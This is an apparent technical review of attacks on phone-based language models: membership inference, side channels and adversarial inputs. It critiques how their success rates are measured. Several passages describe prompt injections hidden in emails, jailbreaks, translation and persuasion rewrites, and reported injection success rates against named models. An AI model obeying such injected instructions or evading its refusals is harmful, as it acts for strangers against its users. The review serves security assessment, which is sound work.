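# Membership inference, adversarial and side-channel attacks on mobile language models: effectiveness and limits

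## Language models on phones and the three kinds of attack

A mobile language model is a text-generating neural network, usually of a few billion parameters or fewer, that runs on the phone itself and not on a company's servers. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.) Phone makers use such models to summarise notifications, rewrite messages and answer questions. Running the model on the phone keeps the user's text on the device, avoids network delay and lets these features work offline. However, it also puts the whole model on hardware its maker does not control. *LLM for Mobile*, a research roadmap (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), gives this as the reason a language model on a phone has a much larger attack surface than one in the cloud.

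The three kinds of attack on these models differ in what the attacker gains and who is at risk. In membership inference, the attacker learns whether a particular text was in the model's training data. An adversarial input changes what the model does, for example by making it drop a safety rule or follow a stranger's instruction hidden in an email. In a side-channel attack, the attacker learns what a user typed or read from the timing, memory use, power draw or radio emissions of the computation, without access to the text itself. Membership inference exposes people whose writing went into the training data, who may never have owned the phone. Side-channel attacks expose the phone's user, as do most adversarial inputs, except when the user is the one trying to get around the model's rules.

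### One message through the model

Suppose a user receives the message "Dinner moved to eight, can you tell Sam?" and asks the phone to draft a reply. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. A common word like "dinner" is probably one token, while a rare surname may take three or four.

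Each number is then used to look up one row of a large table, the embedding table, and that row (a list of perhaps two or three thousand numbers) represents the token from here on. This step is just a memory read, and its address depends on the token, so a program that could watch the addresses could recover the words.

In the next stage, prefill, the rows for the whole prompt pass together through a stack of layers, and each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. The layers also store intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache, so that the phone need not compute them again later. Because all the prompt's tokens go through at once, the chip can fetch a weight from memory and use it many times, so prefill runs about as fast as the chip can multiply.

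The answer takes a different route. In the decode stage the model produces one token, appends it to the text, and runs again to produce the next. At each step the last layer yields a vector $h$, and a final matrix with one row $u_v$ per vocabulary entry turns it into one score per possible next token, $z_v = u_v \cdot h$. The scores become probabilities:

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

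The software picks a token from this distribution, often but not always the likeliest, and repeats the process until the model emits an end marker. It then converts the token numbers back into text. The natural logarithm of $p$ for a token is its token log-probability, so a token with a one-in-four chance scores about −1.39. The sum of these scores over a passage measures how probable the passage is under the model, and most membership inference starts from some version of that sum.

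Decoding reads nearly all the active weights from memory for each token, so its speed depends mainly on how fast memory can deliver them. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on an Orange Pi, a development board with a Rockchip 3588 chip. Prefill of a 512-token prompt took 164 seconds on the CPU. The chip's neural processing unit, which accelerates the model's arithmetic, made prefill 12.5 times faster but decoding only 1.3 times faster. Someone timing the computation from outside therefore sees one long burst followed by a series of short, similar steps, one per token.

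### Fitting the model into a phone

Training usually produces 16-bit weights, and quantisation stores them with fewer bits. In a common 4-bit scheme, a small block of weights shares a scale factor $s$, and each weight becomes $w \approx s\,q$, where $q$ is a whole number from −8 to 7. A model with 3 billion parameters needs 6 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight and 1.5 GB at 4 bits. Storing a 16-bit scale factor for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the 4-bit total to about 1.7 GB. The key-value cache needs additional memory.

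The smaller 4-bit model can also run faster. At an illustrative memory bandwidth of 60 GB per second, memory would limit decoding to 10 tokens per second for the 16-bit model and 40 for the 4-bit model. But the rounding slightly changes the probabilities the model gives to the same text, so an attack's success rate on one version may not hold for the other.

An adapter specialises a model without changing its main weights. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ is 3,000 by 3,000, it has 9 million weights, while two thin matrices of width 16 have 96,000 in total, about 1% as many. A phone can therefore store one base model and several small adapters for different tasks. The base model is trained mostly on web data, but an adapter may be trained on a small, personal data set, such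 as a user's own messages. This can make the adapter a more sensitive target for membership inference than the base model.

Apple (2025) went below 4 bits with an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters, trained for 2-bit storage, which by the same arithmetic takes roughly 0.75 GB. Apple used quantisation-aware training, which imitates the rounding during training so that the model learns weights that still work once rounded. In June 2026 Apple announced two successors. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion parameters, all active for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, which would fill 10 GB even at 4 bits, so Apple keeps the full model in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. A small part of the network selects which parameters to load based on the prompt and updates the selection periodically during the answer. Traffic between flash and working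 memory therefore depends somewhat on what the user wrote, and side-channel attacks exploit this sort of dependence. The larger model runs only on Apple's most capable chips, and *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* put its release in fall 2026, together with Apple's operating systems.

Android's built-in model is Gemini Nano, which was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to Google (2026). The Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 have the version Google calls nano-v3 (9to5Google, *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*, 2026). Its successor, Gemini Nano 4, comes in a Fast and a Full version, and Google builds it on Gemma 4, whose weights anyone may download (Chou and Chang, *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, 2026). Google's documentation listed the first Nano 4 phones in August (Li, *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google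 lists first Nano 4 phones*, 2026), and a developer preview of Nano 4 reached the Pixel 11 in November (石井, *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開*, 2026).

One published file size allows a check on the memory arithmetic. In July 2026 Google showed Gemma 4 E2B, the smaller of the two Gemma models behind Nano 4, running offline on the Pixel 10's AI chip. Hardwareluxx's *Lokales KI-Modell* gives the package size as 3.11 GB. The model has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion with the embeddings. If the package is nearly all weights, it uses an average of just under 5 bits per parameter, counting the embeddings.

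### Where the attacker stands

What an attacker can do depends more on their access to the model than on their skill. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, while one with white-box access has the model's weights.

| Position | What the attacker has | What it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Sender of content | A way to put an email, message or web page in front of the model; usually no sight of the answer | Adversarial inputs |
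| Co-located app | An ordinary program on the same phone, which may query a shared model and share hardware with it | Side channels; black-box membership inference |
| Holder of the device or model file | The weights, or a phone to open up and instrument | White-box membership inference; preparing adversarial inputs; rehearsing side-channel attacks |
| Person nearby | An antenna close to the phone, or a probe on its power supply | Electromagnetic and power side channels |
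| Network observer | The size and timing of encrypted traffic | Nothing from purely local inference; a side channel once the assistant passes a request to a server |

Black-box access is easy to get. Apple (2025) gave app developers direct access to its on-device model through the Foundation Models framework, and Google offers Android developers a comparable interface for prompts. The network observer's row matters because phone assistants often use models both on the phone and on servers. Apple's family of models, for example, includes three that run on servers.

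An attacker can also combine positions. For example, they can buy the same kind of phone as the victim, study the model on it for as long as necessary, and then attack from the weaker position of someone who sends the victim an email.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of research on mobile AI security, similarly divide attackers into those who control the input, those who reach the model file and those who observe or disturb the running computation. They rate control of the input as the less practical assumption, since the phone's owner normally decides what goes into the model. That is fair for an app that classifies the owner's photographs, but much less convincing for a language model that summarises messages from other people. Their judgement on the running computation applies better to language models. They argue that watching a model run on one's own modified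 phone is practical, but that watching another user's live session is considerably harder. Stealing a user's text through a side channel nearly always requires watching that user's live session.

### Copying the model file

Going from black-box to white-box access can be as simple as unpacking an app. Anyone can download an Android app's package and open it. If the developer put a model inside without encrypting it, an attacker can find the file by its name or format and copy it to a desktop computer. The attacker can then compute the exact log-probability of any text and run as many queries as the computer allows, without the developer seeing them. With some more work, the attacker can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output and so help guide a search for adversarial inputs. The attacker can use the same copy to prepare attacks on every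 phone that carries that model.

The extra work arises because phone formats usually leave out what is needed to compute gradients, but this is not much of a barrier. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes REOM, a tool that converts such files back into a form that supports gradients. It worked on 92.6% of 244 models from real apps. White-box attacks on the models then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for black-box attacks.

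In *SoK*, an earlier systematisation of model theft, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected about 210,000 Android packages and found some 16,500 models in them, roughly 3,000 of them distinct. They could extract 48.81% of all the models as plain, readable files, but only 33.83% of the distinct ones. This gap suggests that developers give the least protection to models that many apps share. The extraction rate rose over the period they studied, 2020 to 2023.

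Encryption gives limited protection because the phone has to decrypt a model before running it, which may leave a readable copy in memory. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models from compiled programs, cites an earlier study by Sun and others in which 41% of machine-learning apps left their models unprotected, and models could still be extracted from 66% of the protected apps. Nayan and colleagues tried the memory-reading tool from the same line of work on 10 randomly chosen encrypted models and did not recover a complete, useful copy of any. Some apps resisted instrumentation, others required a phone number from a particular country, and banking apps required a local bank account before they would run the model. Ten is a small sample, but the obstacles are believable, and they suggest that 66% is closer to what a patient attacker might get from well-chosen apps than to a general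 rate.

Another tool, DeMistify, runs the model through the app's own code, which avoids having to work with the model's file format. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 apps (82.73%). Reusing a model gives an attacker less than reading its weights, because a model that only answers queries can still be a black box to the attacker.

Hardly any of these models were language models, so the numbers do not transfer directly. Gemini Nano and Apple's models come with the operating system, so an attacker cannot get them by unpacking an app. But an attacker may not need to steal Gemini Nano 4, because the model it is based on, Gemma 4, is publicly downloadable and gives anyone white-box access to a closely related model. Attacks on image models have exploited this kind of relationship. Huang and colleagues' Smart App Attack identified the public model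 from which an app's private model was derived, used it to build adversarial inputs, and succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps.

Having the model's weights is not enough for an adversarial or side-channel attack, as Huang and colleagues stress. The attacker must still get the adversarial text to the victim's model, and a copied model file contains nothing the victim has typed. White-box access to the base model only helps prepare these two attacks, but it lets an attacker run membership inference on their own computer.

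### What limited hardware changes, and for whom

Phones have little memory and modest processors, and they run on batteries. These limits have three separate effects on security, some helpful and some harmful.

Commodity smartphones have at most 24 GB of memory, according to Wang and colleagues, and other apps need most of it. Developers therefore shrink the models they run on phones, using 3-billion-parameter models and 2-bit and 4-bit weights. A smaller model might retain less of its training data, and it might also be worse at telling its owner's instructions from a stranger's. Each possibility has to be measured separately, because one can't be inferred from the other.

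Limited hardware also restricts the defender. Wang and colleagues used TrustZone, a feature of Arm chips that isolates a secure region of memory from the main operating system, to protect a model's weights. For their 8-billion-parameter model in 8-bit form, which needs 8 GB for the weights alone, a straightforward design added 11.6 seconds before the first word of an answer. Clearing a large enough stretch of memory took up to 4.2 seconds of that, starting the software 2.3 and decryption 0.9; reading the file from flash accounts for most of the rest. They then overlapped these steps with the computation, which left the time to the first token between 5.2% and 28.3% longer, averaged by model and benchmark, than on an unprotected system with the same loading optimisation. The delay is therefore manageable with enough engineering, at least on their board. However, the design only keeps the weights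 secret. Wang and colleagues explicitly leave side channels and physical attacks on memory out of scope, and hiding the weights does not block adversarial inputs such as a hostile email.

Before a model ships, the vendor can use its own servers for adversarial training, which means training the model on examples of attacks. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey* that this training may require too much computation for mobile devices, but the phone doesn't have to do it. The phone's hardware mainly limits defences that must run alongside the model, such as a second model that screens its inputs.

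A phone's limits constrain an attacker only when the attack has to run on the phone. Someone with a copied model file can test for membership on a rented server. The long search for an adversarial input can also happen there, and the victim's phone receives only the finished text. A spying app, however, must take its measurements on the victim's device, with a share of the processor and under whatever restrictions the operating system places on background programs. An attack that needs many queries to a model available only on the device must also run there. Nayan and colleagues point out that even a query-efficient attempt to clone a model through its answers, at around 10,000 queries, would noticeably raise a device's power consumption. A phone's limited processing power can therefore make some side-channel attacks impractical, but it does not prevent most membership inference or adversarial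 text attacks.

### What the existing reviews cover

In the abstract of their survey, Xu and colleagues promise an in-depth comparison of the effectiveness and limitations of the three attacks on mobile language models. They define the attacks and list defences against each, but report no success rates. They focus mainly on phones that send the heavy computation to nearby servers, which is a slightly different scope from what the title suggests.

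Tsiatsikas and colleagues tabulate rates from 17 papers on attacks, which they review alongside 44 on defences. (They give the total as 61 in their method section and 71 in their introduction.) The highest adversarial figure, 99.12%, is for an attack on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. The membership figure, 92% accuracy, comes from models that recognise human activities from motion sensors. The attacker in that case was a server coordinating training across many devices, a setting that the review's own criteria exclude. Both papers listed under physical attacks use side channels to recover a model's design, and neither recovers anything a user typed. None of this makes the table wrong, but the 92% figure does not measure the risk of membership inference on a phone's language model.

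Huang and colleagues give a better account of which attacks are practical, and they carefully distinguish reaching a model from exploiting it. But their five categories of attack don't include membership inference, they discuss side channels only as a means of stealing models, and they list on-device generative AI as a direction for future research.

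## Making the success rates comparable

A 90% success rate means something different for each of the three kinds of attack. In membership inference, it may mean that the attack correctly labels 90% of texts as members or non-members, on a test where random guessing would get 50% right. For adversarial inputs, it usually means that the model answered 90% of forbidden requests at least once, perhaps after dozens of tries. In a side-channel study, it may mean that 90% of recovered messages resemble the originals closely enough to pass a threshold, even if hardly any match word for word. No formula converts one rate into another, but an assessor can compare each with what an attacker would score without a working attack.

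| Measure | Meaning | Score without a working attack |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member | 50% |
| True-positive rate at 1% false positives | Share of members caught when the attack wrongly accuses 1% of non-members | 1% |
| Attack success rate | Share of goals (in some studies, of attempts) that meet a stated rule | No fixed value; compare with the plain, unmodified request, asked equally often |
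| Edit distance | Fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, as a share of the text's length | Usually below 100%, since unrelated sentences share letters and spaces |
| Cosine similarity of meaning | How closely two texts' vectors point the same way, from −1 to 1 | Depends on the model that makes the vectors; compare with a guess made without the side channel |

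### Catching members and accusing correctly

AUC averages over every threshold the attacker might set, including those that would misclassify half of all non-members as members, so an attack that nobody could use can still have a high AUC. In *Win-k*, Arkhmammadova, Tamar and Gursoy (2025) tested attacks on small models they had fine-tuned. One attack divides the model's loss on a text (roughly, how improbable the text is under the model) by the text's compressed size. On a 410-million-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on news articles, this attack had an AUC of 89.5% but identified only 1.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate, which is close to guessing. Their own attack had a slightly higher AUC of 93.2% and identified 27.1% of members at the same false positive rate.

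Accuracy can mislead in the same way. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) ran a simple attack on an image classifier that was 60% accurate overall, but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images it ranked as most likely to be members. Its accuracy came largely from the harmless task of recognising non-members.

The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is a better measure, but it still doesn't give the chance that an accusation is correct. That also depends on $\pi$, the share of the candidate texts that are members:

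$$\text{share of accusations that are correct} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose an attack catches 10% of members at 1% false positives, and the attacker tries it on 10,000 texts. If 5,000 of them are members, the attack accuses 500 members and 50 non-members, so an accusation is right about 91% of the time. If only 100 are members, it accuses 10 members and 99 non-members, and an accusation is right about 9% of the time. The attack is equally strong in both cases. It multiplies the odds of membership by ten, from 1:1 to 10:1 or from 1:99 to 10:99.

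Studies usually test on equal numbers of members and non-members. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, consider this unrealistic in most cases where exposure would hurt someone. Their example is a model trained on data from patients admitted to a hospital during an epidemic, with the rest of the city as non-members. For an adapter trained on a user's messages, $\pi$ depends on what the attacker already has. It may be near one half if the attacker has a copy of a conversation the user took part in, but it is far lower if the attacker is testing invented sentences.

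If one candidate in a hundred is a member, an attack that catches 10% of members needs a false-positive rate of 0.01% for 91% of the candidates it flags to be members. Measuring a rate that low takes well over 10,000 non-members. Arkhmammadova and colleagues used 350, so their threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on three or four texts.

A high score may also have nothing to do with the model. In WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are from 2023 or later. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier that identifies 94.7% of these members at a 5% false positive rate by counting words, without using the language model. It presumably recognises the period from the vocabulary. The paper also introduces a fairer test, which compares texts from before and after a fixed point in a model's training,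 all drawn from the same shuffled collection. On this test, the word-counting classifier's AUC was only 50.5%, and none of the six attacks tried on Pythia models did significantly better than chance. A membership result on a phone model therefore needs a word-counting classifier's score on the same texts for comparison.

### Repeated tries

If an adversarial input works with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

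$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An input that works 10% of the time thus succeeds at least once in ten tries with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

Measured success rates tend to climb more slowly over repeated tries than they would if the tries were independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's cloud model Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the content a model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent tries would have given 38% within ten and 99% within 100. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 3.1% on one try and 20.0% within 15, where independent tries would have given 38%.

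The likely reason is that $p$ is an average over targets that differ in vulnerability. In an extreme case, the attack always works on one target in ten and never on the rest, so ten tries succeed against the same 10% of targets as one try. With an average of 10% and no learning between tries, the success rate after ten tries is between 10% and 65%. An attacker who sees each refusal and adjusts may do better, but someone attacking a stranger's phone by email usually sees no response.

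Many published comparisons don't account for the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported 89% success for one method and 31% for another. The 89% figure came from choosing among 392 responses to each request, and the 31% figure from a single response. An input that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

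Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high, and got at least one successful response for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak (an input designed to make a model answer what it should refuse), also with about 50 tries but with a different judge. That study compared the 88% with a baseline of 31% from asking only once, which made the jailbreak look far more effective than it probably was.

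The number of responses an attack may draw can reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an openly available model. The first attack led by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 responses and the second only one, but trailed by 50 points when each could draw up to five. The researchers also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

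### Errors in a recovered message

If a side channel reveals text one token at a time, with 97% accuracy per token and independent errors, it recovers a 20-token message without error with probability $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%. At 165 tokens, the average reply length in the tests in *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the probability is below 1%. In practice errors may cluster, for example when another program briefly disturbs the measurement, and then more messages are recovered without error at the same average accuracy. Attackers can also use a language model to correct the raw reading from context. This probably works better for common words than for names and numbers, which are often what the attacker wants.

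Side-channel studies mostly report edit distance or cosine similarity because perfect transcripts are rare. Edit distance weights all characters equally, so reading "Sam" as "Pam" in "Dinner moved to eight, can you tell Sam?" changes one character of 40, a distance of 2.5%, even though the attacker gets the wrong person. A faithful paraphrase can have a large distance.

For cosine similarity, an embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity of vectors $a$ and $b$ is

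$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

This measure tolerates paraphrase, but it also gives high scores to texts that merely share a topic. Gao and colleagues used cache traces from a desktop PC to reconstruct users' prompts, and their attack succeeded for 99.7% of prompts under their similarity rule. A baseline that used only the model's reply, without the traces of the prompt, still succeeded for 95.8%. The traces made a much larger difference to character similarity (100% minus the edit distance), which was 76.2% with them and 55.2% without. The attacker still has to obtain the reply, but most of the 99.7% success rate reflects how much can be inferred about a prompt from its reply.

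### Who decides what counts as success

Gao and colleagues set their success threshold by showing 100 participants reconstructions of 50 sentences and asking whether each captured the private content of the original. A majority said yes once cosine similarity passed 0.77, so the researchers counted everything above 0.77 as a success. This is more careful than picking a round number, but it allows large differences in wording. For long prompts to Phi-3.5-mini, the success rate was 96.4% even though character similarity was only 32.2%. The 96.4% is better read as the share of prompts whose subject leaked.

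In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) also recovered text from cache activity on PCs, and they used an AI model to judge whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original. Some of its judgments are odd. It accepted "weight loss surgery" for "weight loss strategies", and a sentence about cyanobacteria and fungi for one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. The second pair had a cosine similarity of 0.451, yet the model rejected another reconstruction that scored 0.532. On one data set of general conversations, the best setup recovered the opening of 61.55% of replies according to the model. Under a stricter rule that required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, no setup on that data set exceeded 44.62%.

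Weiss and colleagues' main results include a column labeled as edit distance, with lower values better, but the values rise as the reconstructions improve, so they are almost certainly similarities. An assessor who read 79% as a distance would mistake one of the best results for a failure.

In tests of harmful answers, the choice of judge can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tried translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate over 150 cases was 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% according to an AI judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read the 50 responses selected for Vicuna and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The AI judge is more believable here, though its accuracy in this test is unmeasured.

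Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of real successes and a share $f$ of failures, the expected reported rate is

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures on the first system, and 76% of successes and 16% of failures on the second. The error matters most when an attack rarely works. If the true rate is 2%, a judge that accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures reports nearly 12%.

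### Preparation, queries and laboratory conditions

Two attacks with the same success rate can require very different numbers of queries and amounts of time. Weiss and colleagues' attacker first has to learn which cache patterns correspond to which tokens, by querying the victim's own model while measuring the cache. With 250 purpose-made queries, this took about six minutes and the attack passed 55% success. With ordinary-looking questions, which would attract less attention, it took about 7,650 queries and three hours to reach 53%. The attacker must also repeat the profiling whenever the victim's model process restarts.

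An attacker can do much of the work of finding an adversarial input before contacting the victim. One attack in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison counts as a single try because the target model gives one final response per request. However, finding the input for that attack took 250 rounds of search with 512 candidates each, or 128,000 candidates in total.

Attacks tend to succeed more often in laboratory conditions. Weiss and colleagues achieved a 61.55% success rate by recording cache traces for individual tokens and assembling them to match existing texts. When they attacked a live assistant program running the same kind of model on a PC, the rate fell to 30.12%. The setting also matters for adversarial inputs. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without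 added safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

### A record for every result

An assessor can track these differences by filling in the same eight entries for each result. The example is one of Nguyen and colleagues' attacks, which rewrites a request using five persuasion techniques. The target entry should also give the number of bits per weight if known, and the assessor should mark any missing information as unknown. With only 50 requests, a result of 22% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 35%.

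| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Device, model and software | Llama 2-7B under Ollama, a program for running models locally; not a phone |
| Attacker's position | Access to the model and the device | Can send requests and read the answers |
| Success rule | Measure, threshold and judge | AI judge scores the answer above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Result | Rate and number of cases; for membership inference, also the share of members | 22% of 50 requests |
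| Baseline | Result of the trivial method under the same rule | 0% for the plain request asked once; 50% when asked 100 times |
| Tries | Number allowed per target | Five |
| Preparation | Queries, computing time and labelled data needed beforehand | A 30-billion-parameter model rewrites each request |
| Conditions | Laboratory or live use, settings and active defences | Laboratory test with some randomness in the answers |

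## How membership inference works and what access it needs

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of each next token in the training texts. If "Dinner moved to eight, can you tell Sam?" is in the training data, some of those adjustments raised the probability of "Sam" after "can you tell". Much of the improvement carries over to other messages about dinner, but a small part usually helps only with this message, and membership inference tries to detect that part.

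How much better a model does on its training texts than on new ones depends on how the developer trained it. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that base models typically train on each text only once or a few times, and end up almost equally good at both. An adapter may train on the same small data set several times, which widens the gap. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in GPT-2-style models trained for the study, texts from late in training were easier to detect than early ones, presumably because later adjustments partly overwrite earlier ones.

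### Scores from a single model

The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the candidate text $x$, which is the average token log-probability with the sign reversed:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_t$. Suppose a text has six tokens with log-probabilities −1, −7, −1, −1, −5 and −1. They add up to −16, so the loss is 16/6, or 2.67. The attacker picks a threshold and calls every text with a lower loss a member.

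A text's loss also depends on how easy the text is to predict. "Happy birthday to you, happy birthday to you" has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data, and a message full of unusual surnames has a high one. These differences are usually much larger than the effect of training on a text, so a threshold on the loss mostly sorts texts by difficulty. The other scores are meant to correct for this.

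One correction divides the loss by the text's size in bytes after compression with zlib, a standard compression program:

$$\frac{L(x)}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

A low score suggests that the text was in the training data. Repetitive text compresses well, so dividing its loss by the small compressed size raises its score, which offsets the low loss. If the six-token text compresses to 30 bytes, its score is 0.089. However, zlib mainly exploits repetition, so it does little to correct the score of a stock phrase like "How are you today?" Because the loss is an average while the compressed size grows with length, scores are only comparable between texts of similar length.

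The neighbourhood comparison measures difficulty with the target model itself. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, create $n$ near-copies $\tilde{x}_1,\dots,\tilde{x}_n$ of the candidate and subtract their average loss:

$$L(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\tilde{x}_i)$$

If the model did not train on the original, it should assign about the same probability to a neighbour such as "Lunch moved to eight, can you tell Sam?" If it assigns a much higher probability to the original than to its neighbours, so that the score is well below zero, it probably trained on the original. Mattern and colleagues used 100 neighbours, each with one word replaced by a second language model, BERT. They gave BERT a degraded version of the original word instead of hiding it completely, because without any information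 about the word, BERT might turn "The movie was great" into "The movie was bad". The attack needs about a hundred times as many queries as using the loss alone, and clumsy replacements can ruin it by raising the neighbours' loss for members and non-members alike.

Min-k ignores the easy tokens. It takes the set $S$ of the $k$% of tokens with the lowest log-probabilities and averages those:

$$\text{Min-k}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

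A new text will probably contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability. If the text was in the training data, training will have raised the probability of those words, so a score closer to zero suggests membership. In the example, the lowest third consists of −7 and −5, which average −6.

Win-k, the attack Arkhmammadova and colleagues designed for small models, first averages the log-probabilities over every run of $w$ consecutive tokens:

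$$s_j = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=j}^{j+w-1}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

It then averages the lowest window scores, using as many windows as Min-k would use tokens. With windows of two tokens, the example has five window scores: −4, −4, −1, −3 and −3. The two lowest average to a Win-k score of −4.

### Why averaging might help in small models

A small model estimates probabilities less accurately than a large one, and this especially affects Min-k because it selects the lowest values. A token's value can be among the lowest because the token is surprising or because the model underestimated its probability. Averaging over neighbouring tokens makes the second case less likely. If their errors are independent and have equal variance, averaging over $w$ tokens divides the error variance by $w$, so a window of two tokens halves it.

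Arkhmammadova and colleagues illustrate the effect with one member and one non-member on a fine-tuned GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters. Windowing reduced the variance of scores within the text from 4.72 to 1.21 for the member and from 10.25 to 2.24 for the non-member. But these variances also include real differences between easy and hard words, which averaging smooths away along with the errors. In the six-token example, both lowest windows contain the −7, and the −5 no longer affects the score.

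Their own tests of window size fit the noise explanation poorly. Windows of two to four tokens often worked best on the smaller models, and windows of eight to ten on the larger ones, such as Pythia with a billion parameters. If noise in small models were the main problem, the smallest models should benefit from the longest windows. Averaging may well help, but probably not only for the reason they give. They also report the best result over many settings of $k$ and $w$, whereas a real attacker has to choose the settings without knowing which texts are members.

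### LiRA: comparing the model with others like it

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, measures directly how much difference training on a particular text makes. The attacker trains many reference models (also called shadow models) that resemble the target, each on a random half of a pool of similar data. Any text in the pool is then in the training data of about half the models. The attacker records each model's loss on the candidate and gets two groups of numbers, one from models that trained on the text and one from models that did not. A bell curve fitted to each group summarises it by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Finally, the attacker measures the target model's loss $\ell$ on the candidate and computes

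$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $\ell$. A ratio above 1 favours membership.

Suppose that, on the text with a loss of 2.67, the reference models average 2.60 if they were trained on it and 2.90 if they weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. The target's loss is 0.7 standard deviations from the first mean and 2.3 from the second, so the likelihood ratio is $e^{(2.3^2-0.7^2)/2}$, or about 11. Now suppose a birthday greeting has a loss of 1.20 on the target model, and the reference models average 1.15 if they were trained on it and 1.20 if they weren't, with the same standard deviation. The ratio is about 0.9, which is slight evidence against membership. A method that used only the target's loss would have ranked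 the greeting as the more likely member, because its loss is lower.

If the bell curves are accurate, a ratio of 11 multiplies the odds of membership by 11. In theory, no test does better at a given false-positive rate than one based on the ratio of the two probabilities. LiRA only approximates that test, because it reduces each model to a single number and assumes those numbers follow bell curves.

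The attacker can also leave out the models trained on the candidate and measure only how unusual the target's loss would be for a non-member. With the figures above, a non-member would have a loss of 2.67 or lower about 1% of the time. This "offline" version takes less compute because the attacker can train the reference models once and then test any number of new texts. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, mostly on image classifiers, it identified at most a fifth fewer members at a 0.1% false-positive rate than the full attack with the same number of reference models.

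### What LiRA costs, and who pays

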